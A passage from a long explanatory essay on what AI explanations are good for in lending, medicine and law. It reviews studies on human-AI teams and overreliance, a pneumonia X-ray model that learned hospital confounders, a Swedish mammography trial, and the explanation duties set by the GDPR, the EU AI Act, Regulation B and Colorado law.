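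Who was better at the task to begin with mattered more. If people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but if the AI was better, adding people made the results worse (g = −0.54). In one task in the analysis, recognising birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In another, spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. If so, adding people will reduce accuracy more often as AI systems become better than them at more tasks, unless something else helps people find the systems' errors.

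The analysis groups all kinds of explanation together, and the results varied greatly between experiments. An average effect near zero could mean that some explanations help and others do harm.

### Explanations that people can check

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that people can use it to check the answer. In their maze example, if a system reports only that there is a way out, people have to trust it or solve the maze themselves. If it also draws the route, they can check whether the route crosses a wall. The route doesn't have to reflect how the system reached its answer, because any route that crosses no walls proves that there is a way out. But a route that does cross a wall doesn't prove that there is no other way out.

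Highlighted words and lists of weights rarely allow this kind of check. Someone who learns that "delicious" counted in favour of a beer still has to read the review to find out whether the writer liked it.

Fok and Weld compiled 29 sets of results from earlier studies. In five, people given the system's explanations did better than either people or the system alone, and in all five the explanation helped them check the answer. In another three, people working with the system beat both, but they also did so without explanations. In the remaining 21, they did not beat both. The pattern fits the theory very well, but Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed checking, after the results were public.

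People also need a reason to check a system's output. Overreliance means accepting that output when it is wrong, and some researchers have attributed it to biases that people can't help. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue instead that people choose whether to accept the system's answer by weighing the effort and benefit of working through the task against the ease of accepting the answer. They varied the effort and benefit in a maze task with a simulated AI system, and found that explanations reduced overreliance under some conditions.

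### Explanations written by language models

Most of these experiments used weights or highlighted words. Language models can explain their answers in fluent prose, which people may find more persuasive. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), models can state invented facts as confidently as true ones, so the errors are hard to detect. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), people relied on confidently worded answers about 65% of the time. The researchers combined this rate with how often each model was confidently wrong, and estimated that people would rely on a wrong answer nearly 10% of the time with GPT-4o and 40% of the time with Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model. Both models are now old, but people's tendency to trust confident wording doesn't depend on which model they use.

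*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) summarises other recent experiments, in which explanations tended to increase people's reliance on language models and statements of uncertainty tended to reduce it.

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, tested whether this also happens when people can easily look at the evidence. They asked 208 people to assess eight claims each, such as that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. For each claim, a language model gave a verdict of true or false and a percentage for its certainty, and half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants could use the verdict or ask for more research, and could open the two documents behind the verdict with a click. One group saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the model's uncertainty,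 and a third saw an "explanation" that only repeated the verdict and the percentage.

Participants accepted 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. The type of explanation made no significant difference to these rates, although participants given explanations of the verdict accepted slightly more of the wrong ones (39%) than those given explanations of uncertainty (32%).

People reported using the documents in 68% of their decisions, more than any other source of information. Nearly two-thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim. Warren and colleagues describe an earlier study in which the evidence was behind links to other websites. People in that study followed at least one link only 22–28% of the time. The difference fits the idea that people check more when checking is easy, though the tasks also differed in other ways.

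The explanations seem to have replaced some of this checking. In the group that saw only the repeated verdict, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups. Opening fewer documents did not make people's decisions measurably worse, perhaps because they went back to the documents when an explanation looked weak. Several said comparing the explanation with the documents helped them spot errors in the model's reasoning. Without the documents, the same explanations might have done more harm.

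### Feeling informed and deciding better

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) separates three qualities of an explanation: whether people find it plausible, whether it is faithful to the model, and whether it helps people achieve their goals. A plausible explanation that is not faithful can give people unjustified confidence in an answer. Baron similarly distinguishes the feeling of understanding from understanding itself, which requires true beliefs about causes and the ability to draw correct conclusions from them.

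People can find an explanation useful even when it doesn't clearly improve their answers. On Bansal and colleagues' logic questions, 45% of people found the system useful when it showed only its recommendation and confidence. Among people who also saw arguments written by a person, including one for the second-best answer when the system was unsure, 63% found it useful, but their answers were not significantly more accurate. People's preferences can also mislead researchers. *How people understand counterfactual explanations for decisions by AI systems*, an abstract for the IPMU 2024 conference, reports that the counterfactuals people prefer are not always the ones that help them predict what a system will do.

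Even an empty explanation can seem useful. Fok and Weld cite experiments in which the mere presence of an explanation raised people's trust, in one case regardless of its quality. Warren and colleagues' third group received a sentence containing only information already visible on the screen, so it was trivial in Günther and colleagues' sense. They still rated its usefulness at 4.7 out of 7 on average and said they had used it in about a third of their decisions. The real explanations scored only a little higher, at 5.0 and 5.1. But every participant saw some text, so the experiment can't show whether the empty sentence made people trust the system more than no sentence would have.

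Participants also looked for signs of quality that the documents lacked. Warren and colleagues had removed the sources' names, and some people judged the evidence more credible if it contained statistics.

A lender should test what people can do with its explanations rather than ask whether they found them helpful. It could plant errors in test files and count how many its officers find with and without an explanation. It could also describe a changed application to applicants and ask them what the model would decide.

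### What would help the loan officer

The evidence supports giving explanations to decision-makers under fairly narrow conditions. They must be able to check the answer, or a fact it depends on, with less work than deciding from scratch. The check must be worth the effort to them. They must also have information the model lacks, or be better than it at some cases, because otherwise they would do best to follow it.

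A loan officer can check whether an entry in an applicant's file is correct, but can't know in advance whether the applicant will default. Suppose, as before, that a lender refuses 1,000 people and that 40 of them have someone else's missed payment on record. If the explanation correctly names the entry that decided each case, and checking an entry takes five minutes, the officer can find all 40 mistakes in about 83 hours. Checking every input instead would take nearly 11,000 hours if the model used 130 of them.

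Even with the explanation, the officer would find nothing wrong in 24 out of every 25 checks. If Vasconcelos and colleagues are right about how people choose, an officer who gains nothing by finding mistakes will soon stop looking. Applicants are in a better position to find mistakes, because they often know at once whether they missed a payment and have much more to gain from finding one.

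## What explanations are for in medicine

Patients are usually less able than loan applicants to catch a model's mistakes, because few people can tell whether a shadow on their own X-ray is pneumonia. They depend on a doctor to judge the model's output, who often has information that the model lacks, such as how ill the patient looks.

### Counting a symptom twice

Suppose a model estimates that a patient has a 20% chance of having pneumonia, or odds of 1 to 4. The doctor knows that the patient has a fever, which in this invented example multiplies the odds by four. If the model had no information about the fever, the odds become 4 to 4, or a 50% chance, and the doctor may well start antibiotics. If the model already used the fever to reach 20%, that is still the best estimate, and a doctor who raises it to 50% has counted the fever twice.

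To avoid this, the doctor may need only a list of the model's inputs. But a list is not enough if the model can infer other facts from those inputs. A chest X-ray shows bones as well as lungs, so a model that receives only the image can still respond to signs of the patient's age. It may also detect facts that no doctor would think to look for.

### X-ray models that learned the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Maryland. They kept a third set, from Indiana, for testing. Their main measure was the AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random X-ray with pneumonia than to a random one without. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect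 ranking.

A network trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH scored 0.931 on new X-rays from those hospitals, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. One likely reason is that 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays had a pneumonia label, against 1.2% of the NIH ones. A program could therefore do well by ignoring the lungs and ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one. About 91% of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, compared with 20% of those without. If we draw one X-ray with pneumonia and one without at random, this program ranks them correctly 73% of the time. Another 25% of the time, both come from the same hospital, which earns half credit. This gives a score of about 0.86, and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861.

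The trick is useless within a single hospital. The network scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on NIH patients alone, so it did not really get worse when it was tested in Indiana. The figure of 0.931 had hidden that the network had never been much better than that at telling apart patients from the same hospital.

The researchers then built training sets of equal size that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. Three of the five gave these results:

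| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly an X-ray's hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network appeared and the worse it did on X-rays from elsewhere. Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, so its figures are imprecise, but the gaps in the last two rows are too large to be due to chance.

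The researchers trained another network to identify the hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of those from Mount Sinai and the NIH. Heat maps (saliency maps in colour) showed that it used a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the picture. Hiding the token would not have solved the problem, because most regions of an X-ray were enough to identify the hospital. A further network could tell Mount Sinai's emergency department from its wards without error. When the researchers looked through the images by hand, they noticed that the two used different makes of scanner, one of which stored its pictures with black and white reversed.

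Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). A doctor who raises the model's estimate because the patient is on a ward may therefore be counting the ward twice, even though it was not an input to the model.

### The case for testing instead

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine should require tested accuracy rather than explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium steadies people's moods. Some treatments with convincing explanations have done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they thought removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until trials showed that this was false. In a trial on people at high risk of lung cancer, those who took high-dose beta-carotene and a form of vitamin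 A developed more cancer and died more often than the control group, so researchers stopped the trial early.

London concludes that when doctors know little about causes, a good test is better evidence than a good theory. If a hospital chose a simpler, less accurate model with no offsetting benefit, some patients would go undiagnosed. He calls a general preference for such models a "lethal prejudice". He also notes that doctors' judgements about individual patients are often opaque, and harder to test than a model's.

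His hardest case is a neural network, studied by Rich Caruana and colleagues, that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It rated people with asthma as lower risk than the general population because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. A hospital that used the ratings to decide whom to send home could have killed people. Caruana's team preferred a less accurate model in which they could see the weight for asthma and correct it.

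London replies that the network correctly predicted who would die given the usual care, and that its data could not have shown who would die without it. He would therefore allow hospitals to use a model only for the exact task it has been tested on. This rule is sensible, but someone still has to notice that these two predictions are different tasks. An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem, because the asthma patients in the test data had also been in intensive care. A trial that used the network to decide whom to admit would have revealed it, but reading the model was safer because it did not put patients at risk.

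Testing at other hospitals would not always help either. Zech and colleagues note that a model trained to detect collapsed lungs may learn to recognise the chest tube doctors use to treat them. Such a model could do well at every hospital where patients already have tubes, but miss an untreated patient who has just arrived in the emergency department.

London asks for more than a single accuracy figure. He wants developers to use data from several places and to compare the model with standard care in a trial before hospitals adopt it, and he wants hospitals to keep checking it afterwards. Using data from several places would have exposed the network that learned to identify the hospital. But his comparison with drugs is a little too favourable to models. An aspirin tablet is the same everywhere, whereas a model's inputs depend on local scanners and habits, so a successful trial of a model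 at one hospital is weaker evidence about the next than a drug trial would be.

### False hope and the replies to it

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam also recommend thorough testing, but mainly because of problems with the explanations. They think that when a doctor is deciding about one patient, current methods are unlikely to provide the benefits people hope for, which are making clinicians trust AI, showing how it reached a decision and reducing bias. A heat map of a lung, for example, has the same limitation as the husky's saliency map, because the doctor can't tell from it whether the model responded to an infection or a quirk of the scanner.

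They don't reject explanations altogether. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, which covers a talk by Ghassemi, people should use explanations to audit and monitor systems. The metal token is a good example. Zech and colleagues had thousands of X-rays to compare and were looking for something suspicious, whereas a doctor on a ward has one X-ray and a patient to treat.

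*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that even approximate explanations can help clinicians understand a system well enough to use it, make better decisions with it, and justify those decisions. Justification matters when a patient is harmed and the doctor has to show that following the model was reasonable. A good trial of the model would usually be a strong defence, but it would be weaker if the patient was very different from the people in the trial or if the model's advice conflicted with the other findings. The doctor would then need a reason for accepting the advice in this case. A faithful explanation could provide that reason, but an unfaithful one might only persuade the doctor that someone had checked the advice.

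In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) accept some of the criticisms but argue that clinical testing alone can't prevent people from losing control of the systems they use.

Consent is another common reason for wanting explanations, and *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* treats it as one of the main legal issues, together with liability. But patients can consent to taking lithium even though nobody can fully explain how it works. They need to know the likely benefits, the risks and the alternatives. If a model contributed to the diagnosis, they might also want to know how often it is wrong about people like them and whether a doctor has checked the result. None of this requires explaining how the model calculated its result.

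Patients need to know what a model is designed to maximize. Suppose a cancer model ranks treatments by expected survival, and puts a harsh chemotherapy that offers 14 months above a gentler treatment that offers 12. The ranking could easily mislead a patient who would prefer 12 months in better health. One sentence saying that the model ignores side effects would be enough to prevent this, and would help the patient more than a list of how much each input contributed to the ranking.

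Blackman's 2025 review of the arguments on both sides finds a compelling case against opaque systems that act on their own, but not against every medical AI system that lacks an explanation. This seems right about responsibility, because a doctor who has examined the patient can often give medical reasons for a decision even if nobody can explain the model output that prompted it.

### Clinicians with a biased model

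A doctor who can see what a model relied on might at least catch its worst mistakes. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, test results and a chest X-ray. They then judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused the respiratory failure.

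Each participant assessed two patients without AI and six with it. The model was reasonably accurate for three of the six, and the researchers had deliberately biased it for the other three. Half of the participants also saw heat maps. Without AI, participants were right 73.0% of the time.

| What participants saw | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| Standard model | +2.9 |
| Standard model with heat map | +4.4 |
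| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 |

The heat maps reduced the harm from the biased model by about 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The maps may have helped somewhat or made things slightly worse. Even at the top of that range, they would have undone less than two-thirds of the harm.

The maps did show evidence of the bias. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over, and the maps highlighted irrelevant signs such as low bone density. To use this evidence, a clinician had to notice that the highlighted area was bone, infer that the model was responding to age, and discount its advice. Jabbour says clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating.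 A plain warning that the model overestimates pneumonia in older people might have worked better, but someone would have had to discover the bias first.

Other studies have found similarly small benefits. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviewed 51 studies and judged only eight to have a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons assessed 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the model's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a heat map. The last gain was not significant, and since the heat map always came last, the gain may have come from taking another look at the scan.

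In another of the eight studies, 118 participants who were not medical experts understood and trusted counterfactual images more than LIME's highlighting. These results describe how participants felt about the explanations, not how well they made diagnoses.

*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* is more encouraging, but it included only cases where the model's advice was correct. The explanations may simply have made people more likely to agree with the model, as in the early studies outside medicine.

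*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* describes a more realistic experiment, in which intensive-care doctors examined six simulated patients with sepsis, played by mannequins, and prescribed fluids and drugs for the next hour. Some of the AI system's recommendations were unsafe. The doctors looked at the unsafe ones for longer than the safe ones, but did not spend noticeably longer on the explanations. They seem to have used their own knowledge of the patient to recognise that something was wrong.

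### What the American regulator asks for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) nevertheless considers whether clinicians can review a recommendation when it decides which software to regulate as a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains that, under a 2016 law, software for health professionals is exempt from device regulation if it meets four conditions. One is that it must enable professionals to independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on them. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cooley, describes the FDA's latest changes as incremental.

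Another condition is that the software does not analyse medical images. A model that reads X-rays or mammograms therefore counts as a device, however well its developers explain it. The rule gives developers of other software a way to avoid device regulation if clinicians can check what the software recommends, but it does not give doctors or patients a general right to an explanation.

The "basis" of a recommendation need not be a full account of the model's calculation. FDA staff recommend that developers state the software's purpose and inputs, and describe in plain language how they built and tested it. Clinicians should be able to tell whether the data came from patients like theirs and how well the software performed in clinical studies. For each patient, the software should also point out relevant information, such as missing or unexpected values. FDA staff add that clinicians benefit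 from understanding how the software's logic applied to the patient, but they let developers summarise their general method as, for example, "AI/ML techniques". The guidance is not binding, and developers can meet the condition in other ways.

Much of this is the kind of evidence London wants. The list of inputs would also keep a doctor from counting the fever twice, provided the model couldn't detect it indirectly.

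The guidance excludes software for urgent decisions from the exemption, because clinicians would not have time to review the basis for its advice. Software that predicts a patient's risk of future heart problems can avoid regulation, but software that predicts the risk for the next 24 hours is a device. The FDA is concerned that clinicians will rely too much on software, which it calls automation bias, and it says time pressure makes this worse. Jabbour and colleagues' results suggest that the problem is not limited to urgent decisions, since the biased model misled participants who were answering a survey with no real patient waiting. Clinicians who are able to review software's advice may still not do so, or may miss its errors. The guidance says only that developers may need to test for this in some cases.

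### A large trial with little explanation

A trial in Sweden shows that a medical AI system can help radiologists detect more cancers without giving explanations. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to standard breast screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support. Gommers and colleagues reported the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Radiologists with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% in the standard group, and did not raise more false alarms than the standard group.

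Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. This comparison matters because screening can also find tumours that would never have caused harm, which raises the detection rate without helping anyone. The trial is strong evidence that AI helped radiologists find more cancers, but weaker evidence that fewer women will become seriously ill.

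The radiologists saw a risk score from 1 to 10 for each examination and, on the more suspicious ones, marks showing where the software had found something. The score also determined whether one radiologist or two would read the mammogram. The software did not explain why it marked a spot, but the radiologists could look at the spot and judge for themselves. A mark on an image explains very little, but it allows the kind of check that Fok and Weld think makes an explanation useful. The trial did not include a group that saw only the scores, so it cannot show how much the marks contributed.

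The results of mammography software can also be checked more quickly than those of many other medical models. If a radiologist calls a woman back because of a mark, further scans and perhaps a biopsy will usually show whether she has cancer, so she and her doctor don't have to rely on the software alone. There is no similarly quick way to check a model's recommendation of one drug over another, or its prediction that a patient has six months to live.

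### Looking for science inside an Alzheimer's test

Medical researchers sometimes want an explanation for its own sake, because a model that detects a disease may have found a sign of it that nobody knew about. Prima Mente, an AI company that works on brain diseases, developed Pleiades, a model that can detect Alzheimer's from DNA fragments in a blood sample. The company's paper, *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades*, emphasises methylation, the chemical tags on DNA that help determine which genes a cell uses. The trade magazine GEN reports that Pleiades detected 89% of early-stage Alzheimer's and Parkinson's cases, or 97% when combined with protein tests.

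Prima Mente needed to know which signals the model was using before it could test them in the laboratory and seek FDA approval, according to a customer story by Goodfire, the interpretability company it asked for help. In Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's last layer and found nine features that accounted for most of the model's success at identifying Alzheimer's. All nine were closely related to the length of the DNA fragments, which was unexpected because earlier studies had connected Alzheimer's with methylation but not with fragment length.

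Goodfire then tested the explanation by building a much simpler model, a weighted sum of 11 measurements of fragment length. They trained it on 81 people and tested it on 25 from a different study, where it had an AUC of 0.78. A similar model that used only methylation scored 0.55, hardly better than guessing. Adding methylation and estimates of which cells the DNA came from to the fragment-length model raised the AUC to 0.84. The combined model could not detect Parkinson's, so it was probably not just responding to brain disease in general.

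This is a better test than asking whether an explanation looks plausible, because the simple model would probably have failed if fragment length carried no information about the disease. But with only 25 people, the 95% confidence interval for the score of 0.78 runs from 0.56 to 0.95, so the simple model could be nearly useless or excellent.

Goodfire also warns that fragment length might reflect how the samples were collected rather than the disease. For example, blood cells that burst in the tube before processing release longer pieces of DNA, so a difference in how clinics handle blood could look like a difference between patients. Fragment length would then be a confounder, like the metal token. Studying the network further can't settle this, because the network would use fragment length either way. Researchers will have to test more patients and find out in the laboratory whether Alzheimer's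 changes the fragments. The explanation gave them a specific hypothesis to test, which the model's accuracy alone would not have done.

### Where a trial is enough

A hospital deciding whether to use a model mainly needs to know whether its patients will do better. A good trial tests this directly, and no explanation can replace it. A trial can also provide most of what patients need to consent, as long as it reports results for different groups and someone tells patients what the model is designed to achieve.

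Trials are less useful when conditions change. Suppose a hospital tests a pneumonia model on its own patients with good results, then buys new scanners for its emergency department. The staff may have no reason to think the results are out of date. If they know the model can tell scanners apart, they will test it again before relying on it. An explanation for this purpose can be approximate, and engineers can look for it in thousands of images before the model affects any patient.

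A trial measures a model's average error rate, which doesn't explain why the model failed a particular patient. If the model misses a case of pneumonia and the patient dies, the cause could be a poor image, an unusual patient or a misleading clue, such as a metal token in the X-ray. Investigators who have the X-ray and the same version of the model can cover the token, run the model again and see whether the output changes. If it does, the token influenced the output, and every other hospital that uses the model needs to know.

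The treating doctor can't carry out an investigation like this, and current heat maps are a poor substitute. It would help the doctor more to know which facts the model has already taken into account and how often it is wrong about similar patients. If the model can also mark a spot on the image, as the Swedish software did, the doctor can look there and decide whether the model is right.

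## What explanations are for in law

If a trial shows that a medical model helps patients, a hospital can use it without knowing why it works. A court can't defend a judgment just by showing that the method behind it works. Suppose a program predicted the rulings of a country's judges with 99% accuracy. Lawyers would find it useful when deciding whether to settle a case, but no court could send someone to prison based on its forecast, because a judgment needs grounds as well as a result.

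### Why the stated reason matters

Two American rulings on one dispute show that the validity of an agency's order can depend on the reasons the agency gives for it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, had refused to let the managers of a utility company benefit from shares they bought while the company was being reorganised. In 1943 the Supreme Court sent the order back because the SEC had relied on court-made principles that did not support it. The SEC then issued the same order with reasons drawn from its own experience of reorganisations, and the Court upheld it in 1947.

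Reasons also help people appeal against decisions. Suppose a welfare office tells someone that it stopped their benefits because they spent five weeks abroad and the limit is four. The person can reply that they were away for only three weeks, or that they spent two of the five in a foreign hospital. If the office had written only "benefits stopped", they would not know which facts to dispute.

If a higher court then rules that time in hospital does not count, the next claimant can rely on that ruling. In countries with a system of precedent, such as England and the United States, lower courts have to follow the reasoning behind such decisions. If the higher court gave only the result, lower courts would not know how to apply it to other cases, because they could not tell whether the hospital stay, the length of the trip or the claimant's age had decided the case.

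Vredenburgh thinks institutions have a moral duty to give people reasons. In many countries, however, a private lender may legally turn customers away without saying why unless a statute requires an explanation.

### Causes and reasons

A cause of a decision is something that made a difference to it. A reason is a consideration that someone offers in its favour and that other people can accept or reject. If a judge gives a burglar a longer sentence because the judge has a toothache, the toothache is a cause of the decision, but no judge could offer it as a reason.

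A stated reason may have played no part in the decision. In 2018 the American commerce secretary announced that the census would ask about citizenship, and said this would help the government enforce voting rights. In 2019 the Supreme Court accepted that a census may ask this, but it sent the decision back because the evidence suggested that the secretary had made up his mind before anyone proposed voting rights as the reason.

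Attributions and counterfactuals describe the causes of a decision. They can show that a loan was refused because of one missed payment, but not whether that is a good reason to refuse it. Any justification has to come from someone at the lender.

Whether someone needs to know the reasons for a decision or its causes depends on their complaint. A rejected loan applicant who thinks the lender's policy is too harsh needs to know the lender's reasons for refusing. If the applicant suspects discrimination, they need to know what caused the refusal, because a lender that took the applicant's sex into account can usually find a respectable reason as well.

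The law forbids some grounds for a decision even when using them makes predictions more accurate. European insurers used to charge men and women different premiums, under an exemption that applied only if they had accurate statistics on the difference in risk. In 2011 the EU Court of Justice struck down the exemption in a case brought by Test-Achats, a Belgian consumer group, and since December 2012 insurers have had to charge both sexes the same for new contracts. American law forbids lenders to refuse people because of their race, sex or religion, so a model that used an applicant's sex would be unlawful even if that made it better at predicting defaults.

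### What European data protection law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 22 restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. An organisation may make them only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises them, or the person explicitly agrees. Under Article 15, people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

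The word "explanation" appears only in the GDPR's introductory text, which is not binding, so lawyers disagreed for years about whether people had a right to one. In 2016, Wachter, Mittelstadt and the philosopher Luciano Floridi argued that people had no such right. Wachter and Mittelstadt later helped to propose counterfactual explanations.

The Court of Justice of the EU ruled on the question on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), an Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Her credit score was good, as *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes, so the refusal made little sense to her. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not given her meaningful information about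 the logic involved, and the court responsible for enforcing that decision asked the Court of Justice what Dun & Bradstreet had to do in practice.

The Court of Justice held that a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Sending the algorithm is not enough, because it is not a concise and intelligible explanation. One suitable method is to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. *CJEU decision on algorithmic transparency and secret protection*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, emphasises that the judgment does not require the company to give a complex account of its algorithms.

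This rules out handing over the complete record of a calculation, even if Erasmus and colleagues are right that such a record is an explanation in the philosophical sense. The words "actually applied" should also rule out a surrogate that reaches the same result from different inputs. An explanation therefore has to be both faithful and easy to follow, which is hard to achieve for a large neural network. Counterfactuals come closest to meeting both requirements, because the company can test each one by running the model again.

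Companies often say that their methods are trade secrets. The Court held that a company that makes this objection must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. A country may not have a general rule that denies access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. The Austrian provision at issue was section 4(6) of the country's data protection act, according to the German site datenschutz notizen.

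A lender that buys its scores from a credit agency may be unable to explain them, and the agency could reply that it does not decide who gets a loan. In a 2023 case about the German agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that an agency itself makes an automated decision when it calculates a score that a lender relies on heavily. Applicants can therefore ask the agency how it arrived at the score.

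The EU is revising the GDPR, but these articles still applied unchanged at the start of December 2026. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that member states had agreed on their negotiating position. Talks cannot begin until the European Parliament has agreed on its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The European Commission proposed changing Article 22, but an early Council draft seems to have dropped the change, according to the digital rights group EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

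### The new right in the EU's AI Act

The GDPR's rules on automated decisions do not clearly cover a loan officer who considers a model's score before deciding. Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision about them on a high-risk AI system's output, even if a person takes part in the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person affected considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies only if no other EU law already provides it.

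Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers most of the systems listed in Annex III, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. Medical devices fall under a different annex, so a patient could not use Article 86 to ask why software had marked a spot on a mammogram.

Article 86 of the AI Act has formally applied since 2 August 2026, when the Act became generally applicable. But an amendment adopted shortly before that date postponed the rules on high-risk systems, including those that determine which systems are high-risk. For the systems in Annex III, these rules will apply from 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. A lender could therefore argue that nobody can use Article 86 yet, because no system officially counts as high-risk. That seems the likely result in practice, though the amendment, published on EUR-Lex, leaves Article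 86 itself unchanged.

The amended act also exempts high-risk systems that private companies put into service before the new date, unless the design later changes significantly. On this wording, a lender that installed a credit model in 2027 and never redesigned it might never have to give anyone an explanation under Article 86, although the GDPR would still apply to any decisions the model made alone.

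### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The current rules are in Regulation B, and they apply whether a person or a model made the decision. A lender that refuses an application must state its principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The reasons must be specific, so the lender cannot just write that the applicant failed to reach the required score or did not meet its internal standards.

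The official commentary on the rule adds that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender scored, but the lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence", for example, without adding that the residence was too short. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal factor, the lender must say so, even if the applicant can't see how that relates to repaying a loan.

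This is largely a duty to disclose causes, despite the word "reasons". It helps people who want to check their file or who suspect that the lender used an improper factor. Someone told only "age of automobile" learns that the car's age counted, but not why it should count or how new a car they would need.

The commentary also describes how to choose the principal reasons when a scoring system made the decision. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for people who scored at or just above the pass mark. Other methods are acceptable if they give substantially similar results. The first comparison gave our applicant −2 for income and −1.5 for the missed payment.

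### Colorado's retreat from reasons

In 2024 Colorado passed a broad law on the use of AI in important decisions about people, including decisions on loans, jobs and housing. It would have required companies to tell people the principal reasons for a decision that went against them. The law never took effect because the governor signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, before the old law's start date of 30 June (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The new law will apply from 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

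The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers automated systems whose output has more than a trivial influence on such a decision. Within 30 days of an unfavourable decision, the company must describe in plain language what it decided and what role the system played. It must also tell people how to find out the system's name and version and the types of personal data it used. They can correct false data and ask for a person to reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable".

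The text does not expressly require the company to give the applicant the principal reasons, but the person who reviews the decision must have enough information to understand the main factors behind the system's output. An applicant could therefore have to ask for a review without knowing what to say in it. The state's attorney general has until 1 January 2027 to adopt rules on what the notices must contain, and these could require companies to tell applicants more.

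Companies may withhold trade secrets, but must tell people when they do. They must also keep records for three years, which may include the version of the system they used. The privacy group EPIC points out that many of the industries likely to use these systems are exempt, and that only the attorney general can enforce the law, so individuals can't sue a company for breaking it.

### One refusal under four rules

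The lender's formula gave the applicant 2 points, and approval required 4. The table shows what a short letter could contain to meet each rule, and what would probably not be enough.

| Rule | Position in early December 2026 | Probably enough | Probably not enough |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | In force | We scored your income, missed payments and debt. You would have been approved with an income of 40,000, or with no missed payment. | A copy of the model |
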